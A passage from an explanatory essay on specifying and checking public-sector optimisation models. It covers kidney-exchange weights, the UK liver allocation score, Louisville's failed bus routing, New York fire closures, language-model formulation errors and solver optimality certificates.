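By the formula, people would pick the patient in the top row over the one in the second row about 81% of the time, since 1 / 1.236 is roughly 0.81. The weights measure how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how much more it matters to save that patient. If an optimiser added the weights up, one patient from the top row would outweigh four from the second, whose weights total 0.944, even though nobody had asked the participants whether they would leave four people without a kidney to help one.

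For this reason Freedman and colleagues rank the two goals in priority order, using the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first treats every patient equally and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q. It then adds a constraint requiring at least Q transplants and chooses the plan with the highest total weight.

Although the weights only broke ties, they had a large effect on who found a match in the simulations, which repeated five years of daily matching 20 times. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the weights. Every type of patient had about the same chance without them, but when they were used, patients from the top row found a match nearly twice as often as those from the bottom row. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs who were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. An official told only that the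 weights "break ties" would be unlikely to expect such a large effect.

When Freedman and colleagues replaced their weights with others in the same order but evenly spaced between 1 and 0.993, the results hardly changed. The two sets would behave very differently if they were the main objective, because under the new one any two patients together outweigh any single patient. How carefully designers need to choose a weight therefore depends on where it enters the objective.

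Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. The participants may not have represented the public, the choices were crude (a patient could only be 30 or 70), and nobody gave the participants medical advice about, for example, the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. They describe the work as a proof of concept and say that patients, donors and surgeons should take part in any real version. But they show that a public body could collect moral judgements and put them into an optimiser without great technical difficulty.

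### The liver score and its five-year horizon

An objective also needs a time horizon. The UK's National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in March 2018, shows how much this can matter. It uses a ranking rule, but its designers still had to write down what they wanted from each liver.

Before the scheme, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how the designers compared alternatives. They built one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Using a separate group of patients, they simulated allocating livers by the first model, the second, or the two combined, and compared deaths on the list and years of life. The combined version became the Transplant Benefit Score, which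 NHS Blood and Transplant defines as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a liver from a particular donor, minus their estimated five-year survival on the list. For most adults, the liver goes first to the compatible patient with the highest score.

The five-year limit means that nothing after the fifth year counts. The example below uses three invented patients and assumes, for simplicity, that everyone knows exactly how long each would live.

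| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28, liver disease | 3 | 38 | 35 | 2 |
| Aged 45, early liver cancer | 4 | 16 | 12 | 1 |
| Aged 64, liver failing fast | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The 64-year-old ranks first if the score counts only the next five years, but last if it counts every year. Under the five-year limit, the 28-year-old can gain at most two years, however long she would live with a transplant, because she is likely to survive the first three without one. She would rank first only if the score counted more than eleven years. The patient with cancer has a similar problem. Many people with liver cancer still have a liver that works fairly well, so much of the harm from going without a transplant may come late in the five years or after them.

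Critics have found signs of problems for both groups. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to The Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) questioned the score's results and called for more transparency. The scheme covers people with liver cancer as well as chronic liver disease. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues wrote that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

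The scheme's defenders have good evidence too. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. A modelling study by some of the critics, *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024), also supports part of the defence. It found that the scheme had moved livers from younger to older patients, but also that death rates had evened out across the ages and that fewer people were dying on the list in the short term.

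A longer wait for younger patients does not prove that the score is unfair, since they may be better able to survive the wait. Counting every year of life would not obviously be better, because it would put nearly every older patient behind nearly every younger one. A short horizon is also more practical, because predictions of survival 20 years from now would depend on data from patients treated decades ago. But these reasons should be debated before a horizon is chosen, and a patient of 28 could reasonably ask who decided that her survival beyond five years would not count.

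NHS Blood and Transplant involves others in writing its rules. Its public record, *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, describes working groups of clinicians, statisticians, managers and patient or lay representatives who compare simulated versions of a scheme, followed by a full review after five years. NHS Blood and Transplant has also worked on updating the liver score. The original estimates used as reference points a patient without cancer who joined the list in 2006 and a patient with cancer who joined in 2009. NHS Blood and Transplant found more recent trends inconsistent both within and between the two groups. As of June 2025, the public record still listed the March 2018 version of the liver model. Better estimates of survival would make the score more accurate but would not change how many years of survival it counts.

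### Aims that politics leaves unstated

Officials may prefer not to state their trade-offs openly, despite the advice so far to do so. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, observes that many policies are compromises between people who want different things, and that such compromises often work because nobody spells out the aim. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set the rules for emergency business loans without deciding whether it wants to save jobs or get its money back. To automate these decisions with an algorithm, however, officials have to specify the aim.

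Coyle's main example is the grades that UK pupils received when the pandemic stopped them sitting exams. Teachers had estimated each pupil's grade, and an algorithm adjusted the estimates, mainly so that each school's results would resemble those of earlier years. It marked down many thousands of pupils, including strong pupils at schools with weak records. Small classes escaped the adjustment because they provided too little data, which helped private schools. After a few days the government abandoned the algorithm and used the teachers' estimates. The aim had been to prevent grade inflation, and Coyle writes that nobody had wanted to increase inequality. But ministers had not announced the aim beforehand, and holding down grades school by school was bound to be unfair to some pupils.

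This example could equally support more openness. Coyle suggests that statisticians might have warned of the consequences if they had known the aim. Although the aim was left vague, whoever wrote the algorithm still had to settle the conflict between fairness to pupils and stable grades, and the public found out when the results arrived.

But Coyle is right that openness has drawbacks, and she doubts that it will resolve a conflict where people already distrust the institution. She notes that the problem rarely arises when everyone wants the same thing, as when a bank and its customers both want to stop fraud. Kidney exchange is fairly close to this, since everyone involved wants more transplants to succeed. The liver scheme is a harder case because patients compete for the same livers.

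Of the three ways to combine aims, a threshold may be the easiest for politicians to accept. In the mobile clinic example, one board member might support a minimum of 30 Hillside patients because she cares about equality, and another because he represents Hillside. The threshold still means the clinic sees 13 fewer patients than it could have, but the members can accept that loss without agreeing on a principle or on how much a Hillside patient should count. To set a weight, they would have to name the principle and put a number on it.

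### When a language model writes the objective

Until recently, officials needed an analyst to turn their aims into an optimisation model. A language model can now write one from a plain description, and researchers have been testing how well it does so. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) tested GPT-5, LLaMA and DeepSeek on four problems and scored the variables, constraints and objective separately, because a single score for the final answer does not show where a mistake came from.

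The studies' main finding is that the worst mistakes produce no error message. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that only 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors, the kind a language model can fix when the solver reports an error. In the rest, the program runs normally but solves the wrong problem. The survey's most extreme figure comes from a study called ReLoop. On problems that combined several parts, 91.1% of the programs from DeepSeek-V3.2 ran and returned a plan, but only 0.5% formulated the problem correctly. *NLData2Opt* (2026), a benchmark in which the language model also has to work out the numbers from data, likewise found that more programs ran than gave the right answer.

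The 0.5% figure comes from one model on a deliberately hard set of problems, and newer models may do much better. Eleven experts who checked the standard test sets for *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) found relatively high error rates, including wrong official answers. They also found that most of the problems were simple, so a good score may be weak evidence of how a model would perform on a real bus network.

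*ORSMT* (2026) studied a danger that matters particularly to officials. A language model usually writes the problem out in mathematics and then writes a program to solve it, but the program may not match the mathematics. An official or her adviser might check and approve the mathematics, then receive a plan from a program that does something else. The study tested six systems on 3,034 problems, giving 18,204 outputs. The faults in 1,905 outputs that failed its check are listed below, and one output can have several.

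| Fault | Outputs |
|---|---|
| The program rules out plans that the mathematics allows | 1,232 |
| The program allows plans that the mathematics rules out | 1,114 |
| The two define the variables differently | 922 |
| The two disagree about which plan is better | 203 |

An official may notice a plan that breaks a rule she knows, but she is much less likely to notice that a better plan is missing. Suppose the health board asks a language model for a plan that sees as many patients as possible, with at least 30 in Hillside, but the program instead requires at least 30% of patients to be from Hillside. The correct plan has two days in Hillside, but only 23% of its patients live there, so the program rejects it and returns the plan with three days. Under that plan, the clinic sees 42 people in Hillside, which meets the board's requirement and looks right, but it sees 20 fewer patients overall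 than it could.

One way to look for such mistakes, used in ReLoop's test, is to change a number and see whether the result changes. If tightening a constraint makes no difference to the best score, the constraint may be missing. The survey reports that the test raised the share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus, so most were still wrong. The test would miss the mistake in the clinic example, because raising the misread 30% to 40% does change the plan. *ORSMT* found that such misses are common. ReLoop's test passed 1,056 of the 1,228 outputs it assessed that wrongly excluded plans.

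The test can also raise false alarms. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that a correct model fails the test if the constraint has some slack. A correct program for the clinic would give the same plan whether the board asked for 30 Hillside patients or 32, because two days there already reach 32. Someone who took the unchanged plan as proof of a missing constraint might alter a program that was already correct. The study adds that a test can also check which way the result moves and how it curves, since optimisation theory often predicts both.

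Officials can do a simple version of this themselves by working out a small case by hand before they run the program. A board member who had worked through the six clinic plans would know that the answer should be two days in Hillside and 137 patients, and would see that 117 was wrong. She could not check a whole region by hand, but a program that gets the small case wrong is not ready to plan for the region.

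## Checking the constraints, the data and the estimates

A program can pass a test worked out by hand and still return a plan that meets every constraint but fails on the road, because its input data may be wrong. The model relies on estimates, such as how long a bus takes between two stops and how many children will be waiting. Cautious planners allow some margin for error in these estimates, but an optimiser uses all the time that appears to be free, so its plan often depends most on the estimates that are too optimistic.

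### How one minute becomes half an hour

Suppose one bus serves three schools that start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, with a run of 12 stops for each. The model allows one minute per stop, but in practice a stop takes two, because children have to reach the door, climb aboard and sit down. The model also requires the bus to arrive five minutes before the bell and allows five minutes for unloading. To save buses, the solver has filled the rest of each hour with driving and stops, leaving no spare time between runs.

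| School starts | Planned arrival | Actual arrival | Minutes after the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 | 7:25 | 7:37 | 7 |
| 8:30 | 8:25 | 8:49 | 19 |
| 9:30 | 9:25 | 10:01 | 31 |

The bus loses 12 minutes on the first run, starts the second run 12 minutes late and then loses another 12. If the plan had left 15 minutes free between runs, the bus would have reached every school seven minutes after the bell, and the delay would not have grown. But that would leave only 40 minutes for each later run, so the town would probably need more buses. The model gives spare time no value, so the solver removes it unless a constraint requires it.

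Errors that cancel out on average can do the same damage. Suppose the town saves a bus wherever the vehicle that finishes a 7:30 run can complete an 8:30 run within the next 60 minutes. There are eleven possible pairs of runs, and in each pair the second run actually takes 62 minutes. The model's estimates are 57, 58, 59 and so on up to 67, so their average is correct. But the solver uses only the four pairs with estimates of 60 or less, and all four will run late. An official who checked the average of all eleven estimates would find no error, although the four that the plan relies on are too low by an average of 3.5 minutes.

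Human planners make bad estimates too, but they compare far fewer plans, so they have fewer chances to pick out the lucky errors.

### Jefferson County's new routes

Jefferson County Public Schools, which covers Louisville, is Kentucky's largest school district, with about 96,000 students. In 2022–23 it was short of bus drivers. Schreiner, Lovan and Loller (2023), in *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change*, reported that some drivers were making double and triple runs, and that thousands of children missed lessons as a result. The district started that year with 650 drivers and the next with 50 fewer, according to Government Technology's *Software Linked to Bus Route Disaster at Louisville Schools* (2023).

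The district's transport department also estimated that it would need 100 more routes, because a new school choice plan let children in west Louisville attend a school near home or one further away, according to WHAS11's *Auditing company blames JCPS and AlphaRoute for August bus fiasco*. To manage with fewer drivers, the district decided to stagger its school start times and redraw its bus routes. It hired AlphaRoute, a company co-founded by Bertsimas, one of the researchers behind Boston's bus routes. The school choice plan, the new start times and the new routes all took effect on 9 August 2023.

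The district later hired a consultancy, Prismatic Services, to find out what had gone wrong. Its report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, reproduces the spreadsheet in which the district gave AlphaRoute its aims and constraints. The main aim was to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", with later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. AlphaRoute's note beside this aim begins "reduce bus count" and then covers start times, but does not mention crowding or long rides.

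The district's answers about timing were less certain, and AlphaRoute's notes beside them were tighter.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each child | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10 minutes" | 5 minutes |
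| Longest ride | 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

A magnet school offers a special programme and takes children from a wide area. On a run with 12 stops and three children at each, the district's figures allow 18 minutes for boarding and AlphaRoute's allow nine. The change in arrival time removes another 10 to 15 minutes of margin. It also leaves a child who depends on school breakfast five minutes to collect and eat it.

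Prismatic Services took the question marks as a sign that the person filling in the form did not know what the district's buses did. AlphaRoute told WHAS11 that most of the issues resulted from "direct guidance or approvals" by district staff or from timelines the district imposed. The accounts conflict over who was responsible, but in both, a guess about boarding time became a fixed input. Every change also made it easier to use fewer buses, except that AlphaRoute lowered the limit on how many older students a bus could carry.

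One set of answers in the spreadsheet allowed buses to drop children at school up to 40 minutes early and collect them up to 40 minutes late. Some district staff told Prismatic Services that they had meant this for exceptional cases, but the final schedule used it widely. People understand that such an allowance is a last resort, but a model needs a second constraint to restrict its use, such as a limit on how many buses may arrive more than 15 minutes early.

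The district had also asked for flexible start times "where possible", and the finished schedule had six minor start times around the three main ones. Prismatic Services calculated that these gave at most 26 buses a chance to make an extra morning run, and that only 17 of those buses made four or more runs.

### The first day

Some students had to walk half a mile along a road without pavements to catch a bus at 6 a.m. and ride for 100 minutes. The last child got home at about 10 p.m. A father of two girls, in the first and third grades, told Schreiner and colleagues that their morning bus never came. He said the afternoon bus brought them home at 9:15 p.m., hungry and frightened, the younger one soaked in urine. The district cancelled classes for more than a week. Younger children returned on 18 August and high school students on 21 August.

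Satellite tracking of the buses shows how the delays grew through the morning. The figures below, from Prismatic Services, leave out buses with no arrival record.

| School starts | Arrivals after the bell |
|---|---|
| 7:40 | 45% |
| 8:40 | 74% |
| 9:40 | 82% |

Some of the recorded late arrivals may be false, because the district had not set up the tracking zones around its schools properly. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if delays carried over from one run to the next. Drivers were used to making two runs each morning, or three if they also served a nursery school. Under the new plan, 382 of 554 buses made at least three runs.

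Delay from earlier runs cannot explain all of the lateness, since almost half the arrivals at schools with a 7:40 bell were late too. More than a fifth of the buses serving those schools had to reach two or three of them before that bell. Drivers were also new to many of the roads, and route sheets had grown from about 12 pages to 30 or more.

Buses were still running late after the first weeks, when inexperience might have explained the delays. In a survey that December, 56% of principals at schools with the earliest start time said their last morning bus arrived by the bell, compared with 3% at schools with the middle start time and none at those with the latest. When Prismatic Services visited 12 schools in January, it found late buses at all three main start times, but lateness did not rise as steeply from the earliest to the latest. Twelve schools are too few to establish how much lateness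 depended on start time.

### Guesses about who rides

The number of riders was doubtful as well. One district leader told Prismatic Services that the district relied on "gut feeling" about how many students used the buses. The state required an annual count, but this does not appear to have reached the model. AlphaRoute asked for ridership data in June 2023, after the start times had been fixed, and seems to have received a list of everyone entitled to a seat. Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* reports that staff had told the board that 67,000 students rode the buses, while state data for the previous year showed around 50,000.

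If a district overestimates ridership, the plan sends buses for children who will not be there and needs more vehicles or longer routes than necessary. Districts that know their ridership can assign more students to a bus than it has seats. Prismatic Services mentions a district where a single high school run may list 150 students, because most of them never board.

Prismatic Services also roughly calculated that 500 buses could carry all 65,000 students in three waves, with 60 young children, 40 high school students or 30 middle school students on each bus, so Jefferson County probably had enough seats. But the calculation leaves out travel time, which is where the real plan failed, and Prismatic Services accepts that some runs might not fit into the hour. Its better evidence is Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which had slightly more eligible students and managed with 519 buses. However,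 Prismatic Services had helped to plan that county's routes, so the comparison is not neutral.

### Late routes and missing stops

The district and AlphaRoute still disagree about why the routes arrived so late. The district had expected most of them in March and the rest in May. According to Prismatic Services, the district received the final version on 17 July, 23 days before term, and district staff said they had no time to check every run. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media that the company had delivered what it intended as the final package in May, and that the district then asked for another solution using new student data. Emails confirm that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June. Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) reports that Prismatic Services maintains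 the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute shared them so staff could look at where the stops were.

The two sides also disagree about the roughly 5,000 stops that district staff added after the July delivery, which raised the total from 33,363 to 38,389. AlphaRoute blamed the added stops for the delays, because staff had not updated the travel times on some routes or adjusted the same bus's later trips. Prismatic Services replied that many of the stops filled gaps in the plan. It estimated that 3,000 were for about 1,500 students who had kept places at their old schools, 1,250 were for students with only a morning or an afternoon stop, and 200 were for two schools that the plan had mostly left out. Including several smaller groups, its estimates total 5,018, which would account for nearly all the added stops. Hanlon called the claim about the two schools "100% untrue" and said fewer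 than 100 students lacked a stop.

People disagree about the cause, but the new schedule had more stops without enough extra time for them. Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023), in *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*, quote the superintendent, Marty Pollio, as saying in the week after the failure that the old schedule had "some room for error", and of the new one, "We do not have room for error now." Each bus gained about four or five morning stops. At two minutes per stop, including the detour, these would add roughly nine minutes. The old schedule might have absorbed this, but a bus due five minutes before the bell would be late.

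### Which failures belonged to the model

The model allowed too little time for boarding and too thin a margin before the bell, lacked ridership data, and prioritised the number of buses largely at the expense of shorter rides and less crowding. Some of its stops were also dangerous. In one plan, two students had to cross a multilane road without a crossing to reach their bus. That road was much like the main road left out of the imaginary town's model.

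The management failures were at least as serious. The district mostly excluded its transport department from the planning, and WDRB reports that it refused the transport director's request to take part. It hired AlphaRoute without competition and never checked the company's references, which might have revealed problems elsewhere. Loller and colleagues found that Columbus, Ohio, had begun using AlphaRoute's routes in autumn 2022 and switched back to its previous software in the middle of the year because staff could not make changes quickly enough. Cincinnati was also dissatisfied and had to redo its routes and inspect each stop in person.

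Several days before term, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. The report showed that the plan did not meet the district's own requirements, but the district still launched it. Staff who raised concerns said that managers ignored them.

The two kinds of failure depended on each other. With realistic boarding times, the solver would probably have needed more buses or longer hours, and the board would have learned months earlier that its drivers could not do everything it had promised. If experienced route planners had seen the settings in spring, they might well have rejected them. AlphaRoute's inputs may have produced a bad plan, but the district's management put the plan into use without checking it properly.

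The board faced a version of that hard choice the following spring, when staff recommended ending transport for most magnet students. One member, James Craig, told Louisville Public Media that it would be negligent to plan more routes than the district had drivers. Prismatic Services opposed the cut as unfair and thought better routing could avoid it. The board approved the cut in April 2024.

Prismatic Services' account also has critics. AlphaRoute calls the firm a competitor, but Prismatic denies this, saying it sells neither algorithms nor routing software. District staff accused Prismatic's founder of misleading the board in her presentation, but they accepted 16 of the firm's 17 recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. The spreadsheet answers and late arrivals do not depend on anyone's opinion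 of the firm.

### Fire stations in New York

An estimate can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. In the 1970s, the New York City-RAND Institute, a joint venture between the city and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, built models to help the fire department decide where to station its crews, known as companies. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum derived a formula for how far a company has to travel:

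D = k√(A/N)

D is the average distance from a fire to the nearest free company, A is the area of the district and N is the number of free companies. The constant k depends on the street layout and on how evenly the stations are spread.

Suppose 16 fire companies cover 16 square miles and k is 0.6. If every company is free, the average trip is 0.6 miles. Closing four raises it to 0.69 miles, which adds about 17 seconds at 20 miles an hour. A city short of money might accept that delay to save the cost of a quarter of its companies. But on a night when eight companies are already fighting fires, the same closures leave four free instead of eight. The average trip then rises from 0.85 miles to 1.2, which adds more than a minute. The estimated delay therefore depends on how many companies the modeller assumes are busy.

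The models used response time as a proxy for deaths and damage. By that measure, closing a fire company does the least harm when other companies are nearby, and in New York many companies with others nearby were in crowded, poor districts with frequent fires. The city closed companies in such districts, including the South Bronx, while fires were destroying much of the housing there.

Rodrick and Deborah Wallace, who studied the fires and their effects on public health, argued that the closures helped fires spread through whole neighbourhoods and drove people from their homes. They thought the models had lent scientific authority to a political decision. The modellers defended their work by saying that nobody had reliable data on how much harm each minute of delay caused, and that their methods helped a city short of money make cuts where response times would worsen least.

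This is a reasonable defence of using response time, but it gives less support for treating a small average increase as harmless, because an extra minute matters more where a fire can spread to the building next door. Arson and abandoned buildings also contributed to the fires, so it is hard to tell how much of the destruction the closures caused.

### What to check before launch

Officials could have found most of these problems by checking the plan and its inputs against real conditions. No one needed to follow a solver's search to find any of them.

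The first check is to drive the routes in a bus, at the hour when the bus will run. In Louisville this would have exposed the missing crossings, the roads where a bus had no room to turn, and the directions that sent buses over the river into Indiana and back. Nobody could have driven every run in 23 days, but driving a few dozen of the tightest would have been enough to warn the district. Test drives without children don't measure boarding times, so someone also has to ride along on a normal school day and time the boarding. The district could have replaced its "60?" with a measurement on almost any morning after June 2021. WDRB reports that the district planned a longer practice period for drivers for 2024.

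Next, officials can replay past days. Analysts test the new plan on paper against the traffic, absences and breakdowns of 20 or 30 real mornings from the previous year, carrying each delay into the next run. A replay would probably have shown lateness building up at the 8:40 and 9:40 schools, though Jefferson County could have done only part of it without regular counts of riders. In New York, replaying the worst nights would have shown the effect of closures when many companies were already out, which a yearly average could hide.

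Varying the doubtful inputs takes even less work, and the question marks in Jefferson County's spreadsheet already showed which inputs to vary. Analysts can test how fragile the plan is by keeping it fixed, changing 30 seconds per stop to 60, and counting how many buses arrive late. They can also run the solver again with 60 seconds to see how many more buses a safer plan would need. Jefferson County contracted for two scenarios and then spent $65,000 on two more. But two of the four were identical, and the district gave the same uncertain answers about boarding and arrival times in all of them.

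A pilot can reveal problems that nobody thought to list. In March 2022 the district planned to move a few schools to a later start that August, but then decided to change everything at once a year later. A pilot might have revealed the late afternoon collections, the 12-hour days that some drivers ended up working, and the trouble with the new route sheets, while the old system still served most children. However, if only a few schools change, the rest of the fleet can cover for their late buses, which makes the plan look better than it is. A fairer trial would include all the schools and buses in one part of the county, with the full three runs each morning and no help from outside.

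Finally, officials should set a date after which the plan may not change. About half of the applications for choice, magnet and transfer places reached Jefferson County between May and August, nearly 4,000 of them in August. Each new place could mean another stop. Prismatic Services recommended a firm enrolment cut-off, and six of the seven comparable districts it asked had finished routing by July. A cut-off would have kept thousands of untimed stops out of the plan, or forced staff to recalculate the times before term. Children who enrol later still need transport, so a district might keep some vans and spare drivers for them until it next revises the routes.

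The date also needs to apply to the supplier, and it needs a fallback. If routes due in May have not arrived by early July, somebody must have the authority to run something else. In July 2023 the old routes no longer matched the new school places or start times, and there were fewer drivers to run them, so the district had to choose between an unchecked plan and a late start to term. A late start would have meant missing lessons, but the district lost more than a week of them anyway.

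## Checking the answer without following the search

Test drives and replays compare a plan with real conditions. Officials also need to know whether the software solved the problem they gave it. They can find out without following the search, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. San Francisco's 133 schools had more possible schedules than anyone could list, but an official can check a finished schedule against a rule about start times by reading the 133 start times.

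Officials can ask whether the plan meets every constraint, how far it is from the best possible plan, and what relaxing a constraint would be worth. Anyone with the plan and the list of constraints can answer the first question by going down the list. If a second analyst writes this check from the officials' own rules instead of from the program, it will also catch a rule that the program left out. Officials need a certificate from the solver to judge how far the plan is from the best possible one.

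### A proof in a few lines

Suppose a health board has 100 nurse shifts and 80 van days to use next month. A vaccination session sees 35 patients and takes two nurse shifts and one van day. A screening session sees 25 patients and takes one nurse shift and two van days. If x is the number of vaccination sessions and y the number of screening sessions, the board wants to make 35x + 25y as large as possible, subject to:

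- 2x + y ≤ 100 (nurse shifts)
- x + 2y ≤ 80 (van days)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

This is a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and constraints are all weighted sums and the quantities may be fractions. On a graph, the feasible plans form a four-sided shape, and one of its corners is always a best plan. One corner is the plan with no sessions, and the other three are below.

| Vaccination sessions | Screening sessions | Nurse shifts | Van days | Patients |
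|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 1,750 |
| 40 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 1,900 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 1,000 |

The best plan has 40 vaccination sessions and 20 screening sessions. A real problem may have thousands of variables and far too many corners to list, so the solver also supplies a dual price for each constraint. Here the dual prices are 15 patients for a nurse shift and 5 for a van day, and they prove that no plan does better:

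- 15 × (2x + y) + 5 × (x + 2y) = 35x + 25y
- 15 × 100 + 5 × 80 = 1,900

If the board values each nurse shift at 15 patients and each van day at 5, the total value of the resources any plan uses is exactly the number of patients seen under that plan. No plan can use more than 100 nurse shifts and 80 van days, so at most 1,900 patients can be seen.

The checker does not need to know how the solver found the prices. Suppose a faulty solver gave 20 for a nurse shift and 5 for a van day. A vaccination session would then use resources worth 45 patients and a screening session would use resources worth 30, which in each case is more than the number of patients seen. The total, 20 × 100 + 5 × 80 = 2,400, is still an upper limit, although a less useful one. With bad prices, the checker may be unable to confirm that a plan is the best one when it is, but will not accept a worse plan as the best.

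### What one more nurse is worth

A dual price also shows how much the best score would improve if the board relaxed a constraint by one unit. With 101 nurse shifts, the board could see 1,915 patients. If an agency nurse costs £300 a shift and a hired van costs £200 a day, each extra patient costs £20 by adding nurses and £40 by adding vans, so the board should look for nurses first.

The gain of 15 patients per extra nurse shift holds only over a certain range. Above 160 nurse shifts, every van is already at a vaccination session, so another shift adds no patients. The figure also covers only the total number of patients. Ten more nurse shifts would let the board see 150 more patients, but the best plan would cut screening from 20 sessions to fewer than 17, which a board that cares about screening might not want.

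More than one set of dual prices can prove that the same answer is best. Fellahi (2026), in *pyoptexplain*, ran three solvers on a standard test problem with 27 constraints. All three found the same best score, but two gave one constraint a price of about 2.27 and the third gave it a price of zero. All three results were correct. Before spending money based on a dual price, an official should ask an analyst to change the constraint and run the solver again.

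### Whole numbers and the optimality gap

Buses, crews and schools come in whole numbers, and problems with whole-number choices have no dual prices of this kind. According to Fellahi, most solvers return an error or a blank when asked for a dual price, but HiGHS, a free solver, returns a zero that a reader could mistake for a real one.

For these problems, officials can check the optimality gap. Suppose the best bus plan so far costs £40 million a year, and the solver has proved that no plan costs less than £39.6 million. The gap is 1%, or £400,000 a year, which is the most the town could save by searching further. It may save nothing, because the current plan may already be the best.

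The four schools show how this can happen. The easier version of their problem, which allows fractions, set a lower limit of six buses, so a solver with a seven-bus schedule would report a gap of one bus. Further search closed the gap by raising the limit to seven, and the schedule stayed the same. *Advances in Global Solvers for 3D Vision* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how branch and bound is used to interpret images, explains that the method can continue until the gap is as small as the user wants. However, the last fraction of a percent may take a long time.

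Officials should ask for the gap in money as well as a percentage. If an analyst adds £60 million of depot costs that no plan can change, a gap of £400,000 falls from 1% to 0.4%, although the plan is no better. Officials should also compare the gap with the uncertainty in the inputs. If the estimate of next year's fuel bill could be wrong by £1 million, another week of searching for a £400,000 saving may be a poor use of time. Many plans may have costs within the gap, and some may favour different people.

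Fellahi gives a small example of how requiring whole numbers affects the value of a constraint. A factory has to assign five tasks to three production lines. The cheapest plan costs 43, or 41.5 if fractions are allowed. One more unit of capacity on line A would save 0.5 in the fractional version but 2 in the real problem, because it allows a different assignment that costs 41. The original whole-number plan leaves some of line A's capacity unused, so a manager who looked only at which lines were full would have expected no saving. For whole-number problems, changing the constraint and solving again is the reliable way to find out what it is worth.

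### When solvers are wrong

The gap is only as reliable as the solver that reports it. Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. They also accept very small violations of constraints. Suppose a model allows up to 1,000,000 × h children on a bus, where h is 1 if the town hires the bus and 0 if not. A solver that treats h = 0.00001 as zero could put ten children on a bus the town has not hired.

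An analyst who checked that plan against the constraints would find the ten children. A false claim that a plan is the best possible is harder to catch, because the plan itself may look good. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) found that Gurobi, a commercial solver, wrongly reported nine times, across four test problems, that it had found the best answer. A version of SCIP, a free solver, that avoids rounding by using exact arithmetic also gave four wrong results, so rounding is probably not the only cause. These were research problems that called the solver repeatedly, and the error rate for a bus timetable could be very different. In tests that Ihalainen and colleagues cite, exact arithmetic also made solving about eight times slower.

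Proof logging deals with the problem in another way. The solver writes down each conclusion it reaches and the reason for it, and a much smaller, independent program checks every step. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes how this works in SCIP, which its developers consider too complex to prove correct as a whole. The checker needs to recognise only a few kinds of step:

- Adding constraints together with weights, as in the proof for the health board.
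- Rounding. Every cost in the factory example is a whole number, so if no plan can cost less than 41.5, none can cost less than 42.
- Joining branches. If every schedule with Ash at 8:30 needs at least seven buses, and so does every schedule with Ash at 9:30, then every feasible schedule does, because Ash may not start at 7:30.

A person could follow any one step of a proof, although a full proof may have millions. Researchers have also written a checker for SCIP's proofs and verified it mathematically, which leaves much less software to take on trust.

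### What a proof costs

Writing the proof now adds fairly little to the running time. The median increase was 10.7% in the tests by Ihalainen and colleagues. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) reports average increases of 14% to 29%, depending on the method, on problems with several objectives. The increase can be much larger for some problems. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a median of 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long, and six of the 701 that the solver could finish without writing a proof did not finish when it had to write one.

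Checking the proof can take much longer than finding the answer. Ihalainen and colleagues report a median checking time nearly six times the solving time. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* reports a median of 43 times, which it calls too high for practical use. Whether it is too high depends on the service. At 43 times, a one-hour search would need nearly two days of checking, which is too slow for tomorrow's crew roster but acceptable for a bus timetable that will last a year. SCIP's developers report a much lower overhead, no greater than the solving time.

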